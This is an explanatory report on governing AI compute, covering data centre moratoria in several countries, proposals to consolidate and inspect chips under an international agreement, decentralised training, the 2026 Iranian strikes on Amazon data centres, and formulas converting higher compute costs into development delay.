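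Malaysia's restrictions may help AI developers. The prime minister confirmed in early 2026 that the federal government had been turning away non-AI data centres for about two years, according to CNA's *Malaysia’s curb on non-AI data centres seen as ‘strategic throttle’*. That leaves more of the country's power and water for AI.

### Dublin and Amsterdam

Ireland limited grid connections for data centres. In November 2021 the energy regulator told the grid companies to consider each proposed data centre's location and whether it could generate its own power. EirGrid, the transmission operator, then indicated that it expected to make no new connections in the Dublin area until 2028.

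Data centres that already had connection agreements could keep growing. According to Ireland's Central Statistics Office, data centres' electricity consumption grew by about a third between 2022 and 2024, and their share of the country's metered electricity rose from 18% to 22%. In December 2025 the regulator adopted a new policy that allows large data centres to connect if they provide generation or storage to match their demand. A company that would previously have been refused can now connect if it pays for its own power plant.

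Amsterdam and the neighbouring municipality of Haarlemmermeer stopped accepting new data centres in July 2019. About a year later, Amsterdam replaced its pause with a cap that allowed 670 megavolt-amperes (roughly 670 megawatts) of growth in selected districts by 2030. In 2022 the national government froze permits for the largest data centres, and it later confined these centres to two areas in the north of the country.

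In the same year, Meta gave up a planned campus at Zeewolde, east of Amsterdam, after local and national opposition. It has since built much larger campuses in the United States, but these weren't necessarily replacements for the Dutch one. The Irish and Dutch figures don't measure how much building moved to other countries.

### The United States

Most American restrictions are local. St. Charles, Missouri, banned new data centres for a year in August 2025, and several counties in Indiana and Georgia adopted similar pauses, according to KBIA's *Temporarily banning data centers draws interest from some state, local officials* (2026). *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reported that by August 2026 most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction. The total of 632 jurisdictions that took action in *Data Center Moratorium 2026 Tracker* (Adhikari, 2026)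 is much less useful, because it includes places where a council member had only introduced a proposal or staff had only begun a study.

Local pauses are also fragile. Hood County, Texas, dropped its plan for a pause after a state senator threatened legal action and argued that counties had no authority to impose one. Developers have challenged other pauses in court, and several local governments have withdrawn or replaced theirs, according to Mondaq's *Using Temporary Pauses To Develop Permanent Regulation*.

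Lawmakers in 14 states had introduced restrictions on data centres by July 2026 (Data Center Watch, 2026, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*). Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium in the spring, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it would have stopped a $550 million conversion of a closed paper mill (Fortune, 2026).

On 14 July, New York became the first state to impose a moratorium on new data centres. Governor Kathy Hochul's order applies to data centres of 50 megawatts or more and lasts up to a year. During that time the state's environmental department will not issue discretionary permits unless it had already judged the application complete, according to Reuters' *New York becomes the first state to impose a data center moratorium* (2026). The legislature had passed a bill in June with a lower threshold of 20 megawatts. In early December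 a bill with strict rules for data centres was on its way to the governor, and environmental groups were urging her to sign it, according to Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (2026).

*New York’s Temporary Data Center Moratorium Could Mean Permanent Losses* (Getlen, 2026) gives figures showing that New York is a small part of the industry. The figures cover large data centres of all kinds, not only those for AI.

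| State | Operating (megawatts) | Planned (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | 17,378 | 36,406 |
| Texas | 7,036 | 98,633 |
| New York | 205 | 9,797 |

If companies built only a tenth of what they have planned in Texas and Virginia, they would add 13.5 gigawatts, more than everything planned in New York. Digital Realty, which runs data centres, told Reuters that New York's pause would probably push investment out of the state. The company has an interest in making that argument, but the figures support it.

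Other states may follow. In Oregon, Governor Tina Kotek asked the environmental regulator to pause permits. *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits*, from the trade outlet DCD, calls this a de facto moratorium. In October a Virginia senator proposed a three-year statewide pause. A pause there would matter far more than New York's, because Virginia has about 85 times as much operating capacity.

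Opponents of data centres mostly worry about local effects, such as higher electricity bills, water use and noise. Fortune reports that grid capacity, water and secrecy about new sites come up most often in a database of community responses. Developers can answer many of these objections by paying for grid upgrades, bringing their own power or using less water. The project then goes ahead, perhaps at a higher cost, and AI development continues.

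It is hard to tell how many projects opposition has stopped. An earlier count by Data Center Watch, up to March 2025, found that local opposition had blocked $18 billion of US projects and delayed another $46 billion. A project that one county blocks may reappear in the next, so the $18 billion does not measure lost capacity. Khaleej Times reports a consultancy's estimate that 57% of projects worldwide were at least three months late in 2025. Residents' objections, slow grid connections and equipment shortages all contributed.

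### When refusals begin to bind

The usual argument against local bans is displacement, meaning that companies simply build elsewhere. It can be expressed as a rate:

displacement rate = extra building elsewhere ÷ building refused

If a county refuses 500 megawatts and other places then build 400 that they would not otherwise have built, the rate is 80% and total building falls by 100 megawatts.

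How much a refusal reduces total construction depends on how much room other places have. Suppose developers want to build 20 gigawatts in a year, and ten regions can each provide power and permits for 3 gigawatts. If three regions refuse, the other seven can still take 21 gigawatts, so developers can build all 20. A fourth refusal lowers the limit to 18 gigawatts, 2 less than developers want, and each further refusal lowers it by another 3. The first few bans would therefore seem to have no effect on the total, and someone extrapolating from them would wrongly conclude that bans never work.

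Real regions differ in how much computing capacity they can host, so losing Texas would be like losing many ordinary states at once. A ban could also cause delay well before total capacity ran out, if it removed the sites that could get power soonest and left only places that need new transmission lines. But refusals would have little effect while chips were scarcer than buildings, because developers could not fill the extra buildings.

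AI work is easier to move elsewhere than many other uses of data centres. A bank may need its computers nearby, but most AI work can run far from its users, and a developer can split one training run among several sites.

Plans for new data centres overstate how much room is left, because developers often reserve more power than they use. In Malaysia, data centres drew 850 megawatts in 2025, 55% of approved capacity, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia data centre boom enters ‘reset mode’ as resource, funding realities bite*. Even so, Texas has ten times as much planned capacity as New York, so American refusals so far have probably shifted construction elsewhere more than they have reduced it.

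### Measuring the effect

A better estimate would compare places that refused data centres with similar places that did not:

estimated effect = change in the restricted place − change in the comparison place

Neighbouring places are poor comparisons because they may receive the displaced projects. Suppose New York loses 500 megawatts and Pennsylvania gains all of it. The formula gives an effect of −1,000 megawatts, although the two states' combined capacity has not changed. Researchers would need comparison places that are too far away to gain from the ban but similar in power prices, spare grid capacity and earlier growth. They would also need to add up construction across the whole market to see how much had moved.

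Singapore's data centres kept opening for years after approvals stopped, so researchers should date projects by application or approval rather than opening. Governments also tend to impose pauses after a surge in applications, as Singapore did. Applications might have fallen after such a surge even without a pause, so a simple before-and-after comparison could overstate the policy's effect.

New York's pause began less than five months ago, which is too recent for such a study. Singapore's is old enough, but with only one case it is hard to separate the pause's effects from those of the AI boom and Malaysia's own policies.

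### A moratorium to slow AI

A national moratorium would at least prevent companies from moving to another state. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed one in March 2026, partly to slow AI. Sanders's office wrote that the aim is "to give democracy a chance to catch up" (*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). Supporters argue that AI is changing faster than Congress can respond, and that stopping construction would give lawmakers time to write safeguards.

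The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill, cites the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI will "wipe us out". It would stop new construction and work already under way. It covers sites above 20 megawatts that have the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI, and sites of any size that develop or run AI models at scale, so developers could not avoid it by splitting a campus into small pieces. The moratorium would last until Congress explicitly ended it through laws that also required federal approval of AI products before release, shared the economic gains with workers and protected communities near data centres.

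Existing data centres could keep running, so developers could continue to train models on the chips they have. The bill also prohibits "upgrading" existing sites but does not define the word. US compute would almost stop growing if replacing old chips with new ones counts as an upgrade, but otherwise companies could still add a lot of computing power in their existing buildings.

The main objection to refusing new data centres is that AI development would move to other countries. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum called a moratorium a "surrender flag" to China, and the Democratic senator John Fetterman agreed, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (2026). The moratorium bill quotes the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic in support of slowing down, but both said they would want other countries to slow down too.

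Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez anticipated this objection. Their bill would ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centres to any country without comparable safeguards. This is a fairly strong answer for countries that depend on American chips, because a company that moved from Texas to Malaysia would struggle to get chips for its new data centre. It is weaker for China, which makes some of its own chips and already faces export controls. The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China. If the American total stayed the same and China's doubled every year, China would catch up in a little under three years.

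The bill is unlikely to become law soon. Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) reports that most lawmakers in both parties rejected the idea in March, and that the House version had only nine co-sponsors when Ocasio-Cortez introduced it in June. Support has grown since then. Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) reports that on 17 November, after Democrats had won both chambers of Congress, a group of the party's current and incoming House members called for the bill to be passed. President Trump, whose administration wants more data centres, could still veto it.

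## Would gathering compute in fewer places make development easier to stop?

The moratorium that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez proposed would leave existing chips running where they are. Consolidation would move those chips to fewer, declared sites, where inspectors could monitor them and officials could cut the power if necessary.

The most detailed plan for this is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. They believe that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, could cause human extinction. They therefore want to halt progress towards it until researchers know how to build it safely, which could take decades. They concede that governments don't yet have the political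 will for such an agreement.

### How the agreement would work

The United States and China would lead a coalition of countries. A technical body would coordinate inspections, and either leading country could veto its decisions. The limits on training would depend on the number of operations in a run.

| Operations in the training run | Rule | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10^22 | No approval needed | About a week on 16 H100s |
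| 10^22 to 10^24 | Approval and monitoring | INTELLECT-1, Covenant-72B |
| Over 10^24 | Banned | DeepSeek's V3, Grok 4 |

A stricter limit of 10^23 operations would apply to further training of models that existed before the agreement.

Nobody can watch every computer in the world, so Scher and colleagues add a limit on unmonitored chips. Any set with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. They chose 16 because of how long a banned run would take on so few chips:

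training time = operations ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved)

An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Sixteen of them running at half that speed would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24.

Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each country would have to find all larger sets of chips, bring them into declared facilities and register their location, type, number and connections. It would then update the register at least every 90 days. If a country had too many sites to monitor, the technical body could order it to merge some of them.

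A country would also have to give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips, even within its own borders, and then wait for approval. Air freight takes only a few days, so getting permission would take longer than shipping the chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors had overseen their destruction, so nobody could remove working chips from it by declaring them scrap.

The website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has its own version of the agreement. Under its form of "consolidation", large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller sets of chips might have to move them into a larger data centre, but could keep using them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

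Owners of small clusters could accept consolidation only because moving data costs so little. A university that gave up 32 H100s could send a 10-terabyte dataset to their new site over a 10-gigabit link in a little over two hours. Cheap data transfer also makes transport costs a weak way to slow AI development. Taxing or licensing data transfers would make consolidation harder on small owners, so the two policies conflict.

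### What inspectors could find and check

If Anyone Builds It estimates that intelligence services could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents. Whether they could find sites with 1,000 is uncertain, and the search would probably become quite difficult below 100. For smaller sites, national authorities would have to use sales records, compulsory reporting and interviews with technicians.

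The 99 sites in Epoch AI's database hold a little under half of the world's AI compute. If the rest were in sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents each, inspectors would have about 2,000 more sites to visit. By comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors just over 700 declared nuclear facilities under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Merging sites would therefore save inspectors a lot of work.

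The 120-day deadline looks optimistic. Finding the large sites might take days or weeks, but companies might have to build new space for the chips that had to move. If a tenth of the world's compute had to move, the receiving sites would need room for about 4 million H100-equivalents. At the efficiency of today's five largest sites, those chips would need about 3.6 gigawatts of power, three times the capacity of Colossus 2. Owners could still meet the deadline by leaving chips unplugged until there was room, but they would lose months of computing.

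*If Anyone Builds It* suggests that governments could instead work in stages, dealing with sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days, those above 10,000 in the next 30 days, and smaller ones later. This would suit the inspectors but give a dishonest government more time to hide its smaller sites.

An inspector can know where a chip is without knowing what it is computing. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, assesses which kinds of AI agreement countries could verify now and which they could verify after five years of serious effort.

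| Kind of agreement | Verifiable today | Verifiable after five years of effort |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Regulate computations in data centres | No | Yes |
| Detect and respond to emergencies in computations | No | Maybe |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

One scheme to help verify what the chips in data centres do would need special hardware in each data centre. It would also need a separate data centre that both sides had checked, where software could analyse sensitive information without revealing it to either side. Countries would have to build and install all of this before the scheme could work.

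The five-year estimate is fairly cautious, because Harack and colleagues made pessimistic assumptions. For example, they assumed that developers could train large models across distant sites with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors would have to cover small data centres too. But the estimate is not independent support for the agreement, because Scher is one of the report's many co-authors.

Scher and colleagues would give inspectors permanent physical access to the chips rather than wait for the new hardware. The inspectors would start by working out whether the chips were training a model or only running one. Reinforcement learning has made this distinction harder to draw, because generating rollouts looks much like serving users. The most reliable check available today is much cruder and only shows whether the chips are switched off.

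Consolidation might become unnecessary if chips anywhere could securely report what they were doing. *If Anyone Builds It* cites an estimate that the necessary mechanisms would take two to five years to develop. It describes consolidation as the only feasible option until then, short of destroying the world's AI chips.

### Would the limits hold?

The training limits would stop much more than frontier research. The cap of 10^24 operations is a five-hundredth of what went into Grok 4, and even DeepSeek's V3, a model from 2024, used about three times the cap. Scher and colleagues set it low deliberately, because nobody can predict how large a training run has to be before the model becomes dangerous. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year:

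compute needed after *t* years = compute needed today ÷ 3^*t*

At that rate, a model that takes 2.7 × 10^25 operations to train today would fit under the cap in three years. A cap low enough to stop much harmless work could therefore still be too high to prevent dangerous models for decades.

For this reason the agreement would also ban research that improves training methods. That ban would be harder to enforce than the register, because researchers can develop ideas without a large building or much electricity. Scher and colleagues reply that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

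Countries that refused to join the coalition could keep developing frontier AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the rules elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. The coalition would therefore deny outsiders chips and chip-making equipment, impose sanctions on them, and, as a last resort, disrupt their projects.

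The coalition could plausibly cut off new supplies because there are so few chip makers. It would have much less control over chips already sold, including those smuggled into China. Hiding 1% of today's compute would mean hiding about 400,000 H100-equivalents. Linked together and running at 40% of their peak speed, these chips would take about five weeks to perform as many operations as went into Grok 4. This is why Scher and colleagues insist on finding old chips as well as tracking new ones. But a single site of that size would be hard to hide, so the owners would probably have to spread the chips and the training run across many places.

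### Who would hold the power?

The agreement would give two governments most of the control over the pace of AI. Scher and colleagues accept that officials could misuse a system that monitors chips and researchers. They argue that the present course is more dangerous because it might leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. As safeguards, they suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and shared control among countries.

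Their comparison depends on how likely superintelligence is. Someone who thinks it is close will see the agreement as taking power away from a handful of companies, while someone who thinks it is remote will see the agreement as creating an international authority over computing to prevent something that may never happen.

Concentrating chips could also help whoever controls them train faster. If the agreement collapsed, governments would have large, well-connected clusters ready to use. The gain in speed would be small for big data centres, which can already train together over long distances with little slowdown, but larger for the small sets of chips, which their owners could hardly have used together before. A government that consolidated chips without limiting training would therefore mostly help developers.

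Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country with chips could break the agreement quickly. If governments dismantled both the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They prefer to keep the chips so that people can go on using existing models, and they rely on inspectors to notice a violation in time for other countries to respond.

### Training that stays dispersed

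Consolidation would achieve little if developers could train equally well on scattered chips without anyone noticing. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes "distributed" training, in which one organisation coordinates several distant sites, as Google does, from "decentralised" training, in which many contributors pool their chips over the internet without a central coordinator.

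A company that trains a model across ten sites is harder to observe than one with a single campus, but a government can stop either company by sending it an order. A fully decentralised network would have nobody to receive the order. If some computers dropped out, the rest would reorganise and continue, so officials would have to find the contributors one by one. Kryś and colleagues found no fully decentralised training project in 2025, though some developers were aiming for one.

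They consider a network that could both train and run models on scattered computers a harder problem than published weights. Anyone can download an open model, but running it for millions of users still takes a large cluster that officials can find. Such a network could serve those users without a large cluster, so officials would lose that means of control too.

Low-communication methods also make it easier to divide a large run among several cloud companies so that each sees only a small job. Kryś and colleagues call this "compute structuring". It would be hard to detect unless the companies shared information, and work on identifying customers and monitoring their workloads was progressing too slowly to prevent it. In a 2026 study, Rahman likewise concludes that dispersed training weakens rules based on the size of a cluster.

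Scher and colleagues partly anticipated the problem by defining chips in different places as one cluster if they work together on the same task. This would make it illegal to split up a cluster to avoid the rules, but inspectors would still have to discover that the chips were connected.

Low-communication training reduces the need for fast links but not for chips, so Kryś and colleagues expect the largest companies to stay ahead and export controls to remain useful. In 2025, startups in this field aimed to match OpenAI's o3 by the end of the year. Covenant-72B, the largest of the internet runs described earlier, still fell far short of o3 in 2026. So for now, a government could cover frontier development by tracking the largest owners and users of chips, even if each company's chips were widely scattered.

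A ban on dispersed training would also lose its benefits. Dispersed training could let models learn from private data without the owners handing the data over, and give people an alternative to models that a few companies control.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

A government could also try to stop AI development by force, and concentrated compute would be an easier target. On 1 March 2026, a day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Another explosion damaged a third data centre nearby, in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* cites an industry institute that considers this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud company of this size.

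Amazon divides each of its cloud regions into at least three zones with separate power and cooling. The zones are within 100 kilometres of one another so that they can exchange data quickly, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). A region can normally cope with the loss of one zone, but Iranian drone strikes disabled two of the three in the UAE. The drones damaged buildings and power supplies, and firefighting water caused further damage. Several large banks, payment companies and a ride-sharing app reported problems, but AP described the disruption as local and limited compared with earlier software failures at Amazon that affected services worldwide.

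*Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (EnterpriseAM, 2026) reports that a second site in Bahrain suffered damage in April. Recovery has been very slow. In September, Amazon announced that it could not recover data that customers had stored only in one of the UAE zones, and its Bahrain region was still effectively offline, according to *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026).

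By then most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy, though the attack put buildings out of use for more than half a year. The damage also had little visible effect on Amazon as a whole. Its cloud sales grew 39.3% in the third quarter, their fastest growth in nearly five years, according to Boston 25 News' *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period*.

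The effect on AI was probably smaller still. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) points out that the damaged sites were not AI data centres. The April analysis concluded that even a long war would not matter much for AI unless it escalated dramatically. It estimated that the Gulf would probably never have hosted more than about 10% of the world's AI data centres.

Epoch AI also considered the war's indirect effects. The war cut supplies of natural gas to Asia, but electricity costs TSMC less than 3% of its revenue, so the company could pay much higher prices for power. The Gulf also supplies about a third of the world's helium, which chip factories need, but they could probably outbid other buyers. Losing Gulf investment seemed more serious, but the region was putting tens of billions of dollars a year into AI, while total spending on AI buildings and equipment was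 approaching $1 trillion a year.

### Investment after the strikes

Analysts disagreed about how the attacks would affect the Gulf's own plans. CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI* argued that the attacks had shattered investors' belief in the region's stability. *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (Soliman, 2026) argued that the reasons to build there had not changed, since the Gulf still had state money, cheap energy and a location close to South Asia. The location matters less than Soliman suggests, because users would hardly notice the extra delay if a written answer came from farther away.

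So far, construction has continued much as Soliman expected. EnterpriseAM reported in October that work on more than $100 billion of large AI projects had mostly continued without broad stoppages. But insurance had become much more expensive, and one consultant said the boards of several data centre developers were more cautious about new commitments. A slowdown may therefore appear only when companies decide what to build next.

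The strikes have already changed where the UAE plans to build. According to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), the country will probably replace most of its planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi with a network of data centres in different places, some possibly underground. The first gigawatt, Stargate UAE, is going ahead at the original site with extra protection. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, says work is progressing as planned.

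Oracle has also become more secretive about where its data centres are. An executive said the company was reluctant to reveal the locations of those it is adding in the UAE and Saudi Arabia in case "bad actors" found them, according to The National's *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2026).

Even with air defences, compute owners have reason to spread out their hardware. Soliman reports that by 6 May defenders had stopped about 93% of Iran's missiles and 95% of its drones, but about 400 missiles and drones had still hit something. The threat of attack has thus encouraged owners to scatter and conceal their compute, which is the opposite of what a consolidation agreement would need.

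### Deterrence by threatening data centres

Some strategists see the vulnerability of data centres as a way to restrain AI development. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a country tried to gain a decisive advantage through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They would begin with spying and covert cyberattacks, and could escalate to physical attacks on the data centres. Knowing this, each country would have less reason to try.

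Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest putting data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. *If Anyone Builds It* deliberately leaves such a requirement out of its agreement, partly because it expects that officials could shut down a data centre without much harm to people nearby.

Critics reply that rivals would not know when to act. A missile launch is obvious, but AI models improve gradually, and a satellite photograph of a data centre doesn't show how capable the model inside is. In a simple version of the decision, a rival attacks if:

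chance that the project succeeds × harm to the rival if it does > cost of attacking

Suppose a successful attack would spare the rival 100 units of harm, but any attack would bring it 20 units, including from retaliation. The rival then attacks if it thinks the chance of success is above 20%. If the rival thinks the chance is 30% and the developer thinks it is 5%, the developer carries on, expecting no attack, and is attacked. Between two nuclear powers, such a misjudgement could start a war that neither wanted.

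Iran's attacks are weak evidence about this kind of deterrence, because they came during a war and didn't hit frontier AI projects. But Iran has also threatened Stargate UAE, and the builders have responded by protecting the site instead of abandoning it.

Scher and colleagues also accept force as a last resort, and they support consolidation partly because it would make chips easier to disable. But their agreement would set written limits that define a violation, and inspectors would give each side better information about what the other was doing, which would reduce the risk of misjudgement. Unlike deterrence by threat, this approach would require rivals to sign an agreement first.

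### Pacing laboratories instead of moving chips

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government for an international effort to create tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. Like the other best-known calls to slow AI that year, the letter did not focus on where chips are located.

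Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a more specific proposal in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. His plan would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

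These rules would apply to the developer instead of the chips, so a single order to Anthropic, for example, would cover its work at every site it uses. An evaluator inside a laboratory could also learn about a training run before it began, while someone watching a data centre from outside might see only that the chips were busy. Companies would not have to move or concentrate their equipment, so the rules would create no new targets.

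The plan would work only on developers that the government knows about and can regulate. American legislation would not bind a lab in China, and evaluators inside Anthropic could not discover a secret project elsewhere. The plan also has political opponents. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning it would serve the companies it was supposed to control.

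A chip register could help governments find secret projects without moving any chips, because a large purchase or an undeclared cluster might reveal a developer that had avoided the evaluators. Gathering the chips in fewer places would add the most to a register where governments did not trust owners to report honestly or obey an order to stop.

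## How much delay would costlier or slower-built compute cause?

Consolidation and chip registers would make AI development easier to stop. Most of the other measures covered so far would only make compute more expensive or delay its arrival. To compare them, we can convert the extra cost into time. Developers can afford more compute every year, so a price rise reduces the amount they can buy to what they could have bought at some earlier date without it.

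### Converting cost into time

Suppose the compute that a developer can afford grows by a factor *g* each year, and a new tax or rule multiplies its price by *m*. On an unchanged budget, the developer gets 1/*m* as much compute as before. The delay *d*, in years, is the time growth takes to make up the difference:

g^*d* = *m*, so *d* = ln(*m*) ÷ ln(*g*)

If compute grows 2.5-fold a year and its price rises by 20%, the delay is ln(1.2) ÷ ln(2.5) = 0.182 ÷ 0.916 ≈ 0.2 years, or about 2.4 months.

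The growth rate of 2.5 comes from Epoch AI, which measured the computing power of the chips sold each quarter since 2024. Epoch AI put the rate at about 6 in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not yet statistically significant. The table also uses a growth rate of 5, because compute in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year.

| Rise in the cost of compute | Delay if compute grows 2.5-fold a year | Delay if compute grows fivefold a year |
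|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 days | 2 days |
| 10% | 5 weeks | 3 weeks |
| 20% | 2.4 months | 1.4 months |
| 50% | 5 months | 3 months |
| Threefold | 14 months | 8 months |
| Tenfold | 30 months | 17 months |

Faster growth shortens every delay. The column for fivefold growth also roughly applies to AI agents, since Epoch AI finds that the world's capacity to run them grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold.

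Delay grows with the logarithm of cost, so making compute nine times as expensive causes only twice the delay of making it three times as expensive. At the slower growth rate, the 1.6% that the fibre network adds to the other costs of the ten-gigawatt training run is equivalent to about six days of delay, and the estimated sixfold penalty for dividing a run among 10,000 copies is equivalent to almost two years.

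These figures assume that budgets don't respond to the price. A developer that pays more for the same chips isn't delayed. If a 1% price rise instead reduced purchases by 2%, the delay would be twice as long. Sellers might also absorb part of a tax, which would make the price rise smaller for buyers.

The delay also takes time to build up, because a higher price applies only to new chips. If the world's stock of compute grows 2.5-fold a year and new chips become 20% more expensive today, the stock will be 1.4 months behind after one year and 2 months behind after two. The delay then approaches the full 2.4 months.

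### One-off shifts and slower growth

A constant extra cost causes a one-time delay in compute. Compute then grows as fast as before, so the delay doesn't get longer, even if the extra cost lasts for decades.

A cap on growth has a different effect, because developers fall further behind every year. If a rule reduces yearly growth from *g* to *h*, the delay after *t* years is:

delay = *t* × (1 − ln(*h*) ÷ ln(*g*))

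If a government held compute growth to 2-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold, compute would fall about three months further behind every year. After four years, the delay would be almost a year. A tax could have the same effect only if it kept rising, making compute another 25% more expensive each year.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how slower compute growth would affect AI capabilities. It measures capabilities by time horizon, a metric developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. An AI agent's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by the time a human would need. In the paper's model, halving the growth rate of research compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

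They then applied the model to OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which compute grows more slowly from about 2028. In this scenario, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% success rate, the same milestone comes seven years later than the trend suggests. More distant milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens during the slow period. The dates are probably out of date, since AI progressed faster in 2026 than the earlier trend, but any lasting slowdown would still delay distant milestones more than near ones.

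Longer construction times can cause either a fixed delay or a growing one. If every new data centre took three months longer to build, compute would end up three months behind. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, that is equivalent to a 26% rise in cost, and a year's extra construction time is equivalent to a 150% rise. But Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* assumes that lead times lengthen by a year for each tenfold increase in a developer's compute. A tenfold increase would then take about three and a half years instead of two and a half, so growth would fall to about 1.9-fold a year. Training runs could keep growing at the old rate for another year or two if developers moved compute into them from other work.

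### What a late data centre costs its owner

The Carnegie Endowment's financial model, cited earlier for land and labour costs, also estimates the financial cost of delay. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) models a hypothetical 100-megawatt data centre in each of ten countries, adding up its revenue, costs and taxes over 12 years, plus the business's value at the end. In the United States the total is about $10 billion.

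The table gives the model's estimates of how much of this value an American owner would lose. The last column is a separate calculation of how much the same change would delay the supply of compute if it affected every new data centre.

| Change | Loss to the owner | Delay to compute |
|---|---|---|
| One-year delay | $543 million | 12 months |
| Electricity prices double | $441 million | Just over 1 month |
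| Three-month delay | $178 million | 3 months |
| Moderate server tariffs | $172 million | About 1 month |
| Modest server tariffs | $43 million | About 1 week |

The last column uses 2.5-fold growth and assumes that electricity makes up a tenth of the cost of compute. The moderate tariff is 20% on servers assembled in Taiwan. Buyers pay 60% of the tariff, so the price of those servers rises by 12%. Epoch AI estimates that servers and networking make up about 70% of the cost of a data centre, so the tariff raises the total cost by about 8% at most.

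Owners care most about delay because a 100-megawatt site with current chips earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. A late opening only postpones this income, so a year's delay costs far less than a year's revenue. The owner may also have to pay interest on money it has borrowed. An owner that develops its own models has less compute for training and research during the delay, and may lose customers to a rival with a better model.

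Dollar losses are a poor guide to how much a policy would slow AI. Doubling electricity prices would cost a site's owner almost as much as a year's delay, but the chips would still start on time. A year's delay wouldn't make many projects unprofitable either, because it reduces a site's value by about 5.5%, while 5% more revenue adds about 8.5%. Strong demand would more than offset the loss, so companies would keep building, but their compute would arrive late.

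A delay at one site also slows AI development much less than the same delay at every site. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that chips usually arrive at the end of construction, so their buyer can often send them to another building. Developers respond to siting bans in a similar way, by building elsewhere. In the model's estimates, a data centre takes 22 months to go from approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates, the fastest country, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany, the slowest. These are rough medians based partly on announced plans, but they suggest that a company could lose a year or more by moving from a fast country to a slow one.

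### Paying more for power that arrives sooner

A study from November 2026 reaches a similar conclusion by comparing ways of powering an American data centre. Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026), in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, modelled a grid connection, an on-site gas plant and two kinds of solar plant with batteries. One kind converts the solar power to alternating current, as the grid does. The other keeps it as direct current, which chips use anyway, and so wastes less. For each option they calculated:

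speed-adjusted cost = cost of energy + value of the compute lost while waiting

Direct current made solar power 18% cheaper on average, saving 9 cents per kilowatt-hour, which implies a price of around 41 cents. That is more than five times the 7.5 cents that Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume for American electricity, so solar plants of this kind were rarely the cheapest energy source. But once Newkirk and colleagues counted the lost compute, these plants were the best option in 85% of US locations. Grid connections can take more than five years in some regions, and new gas turbines have waiting lists of four to seven years. An earlier study estimated that permits and construction for a solar plant take about two years.

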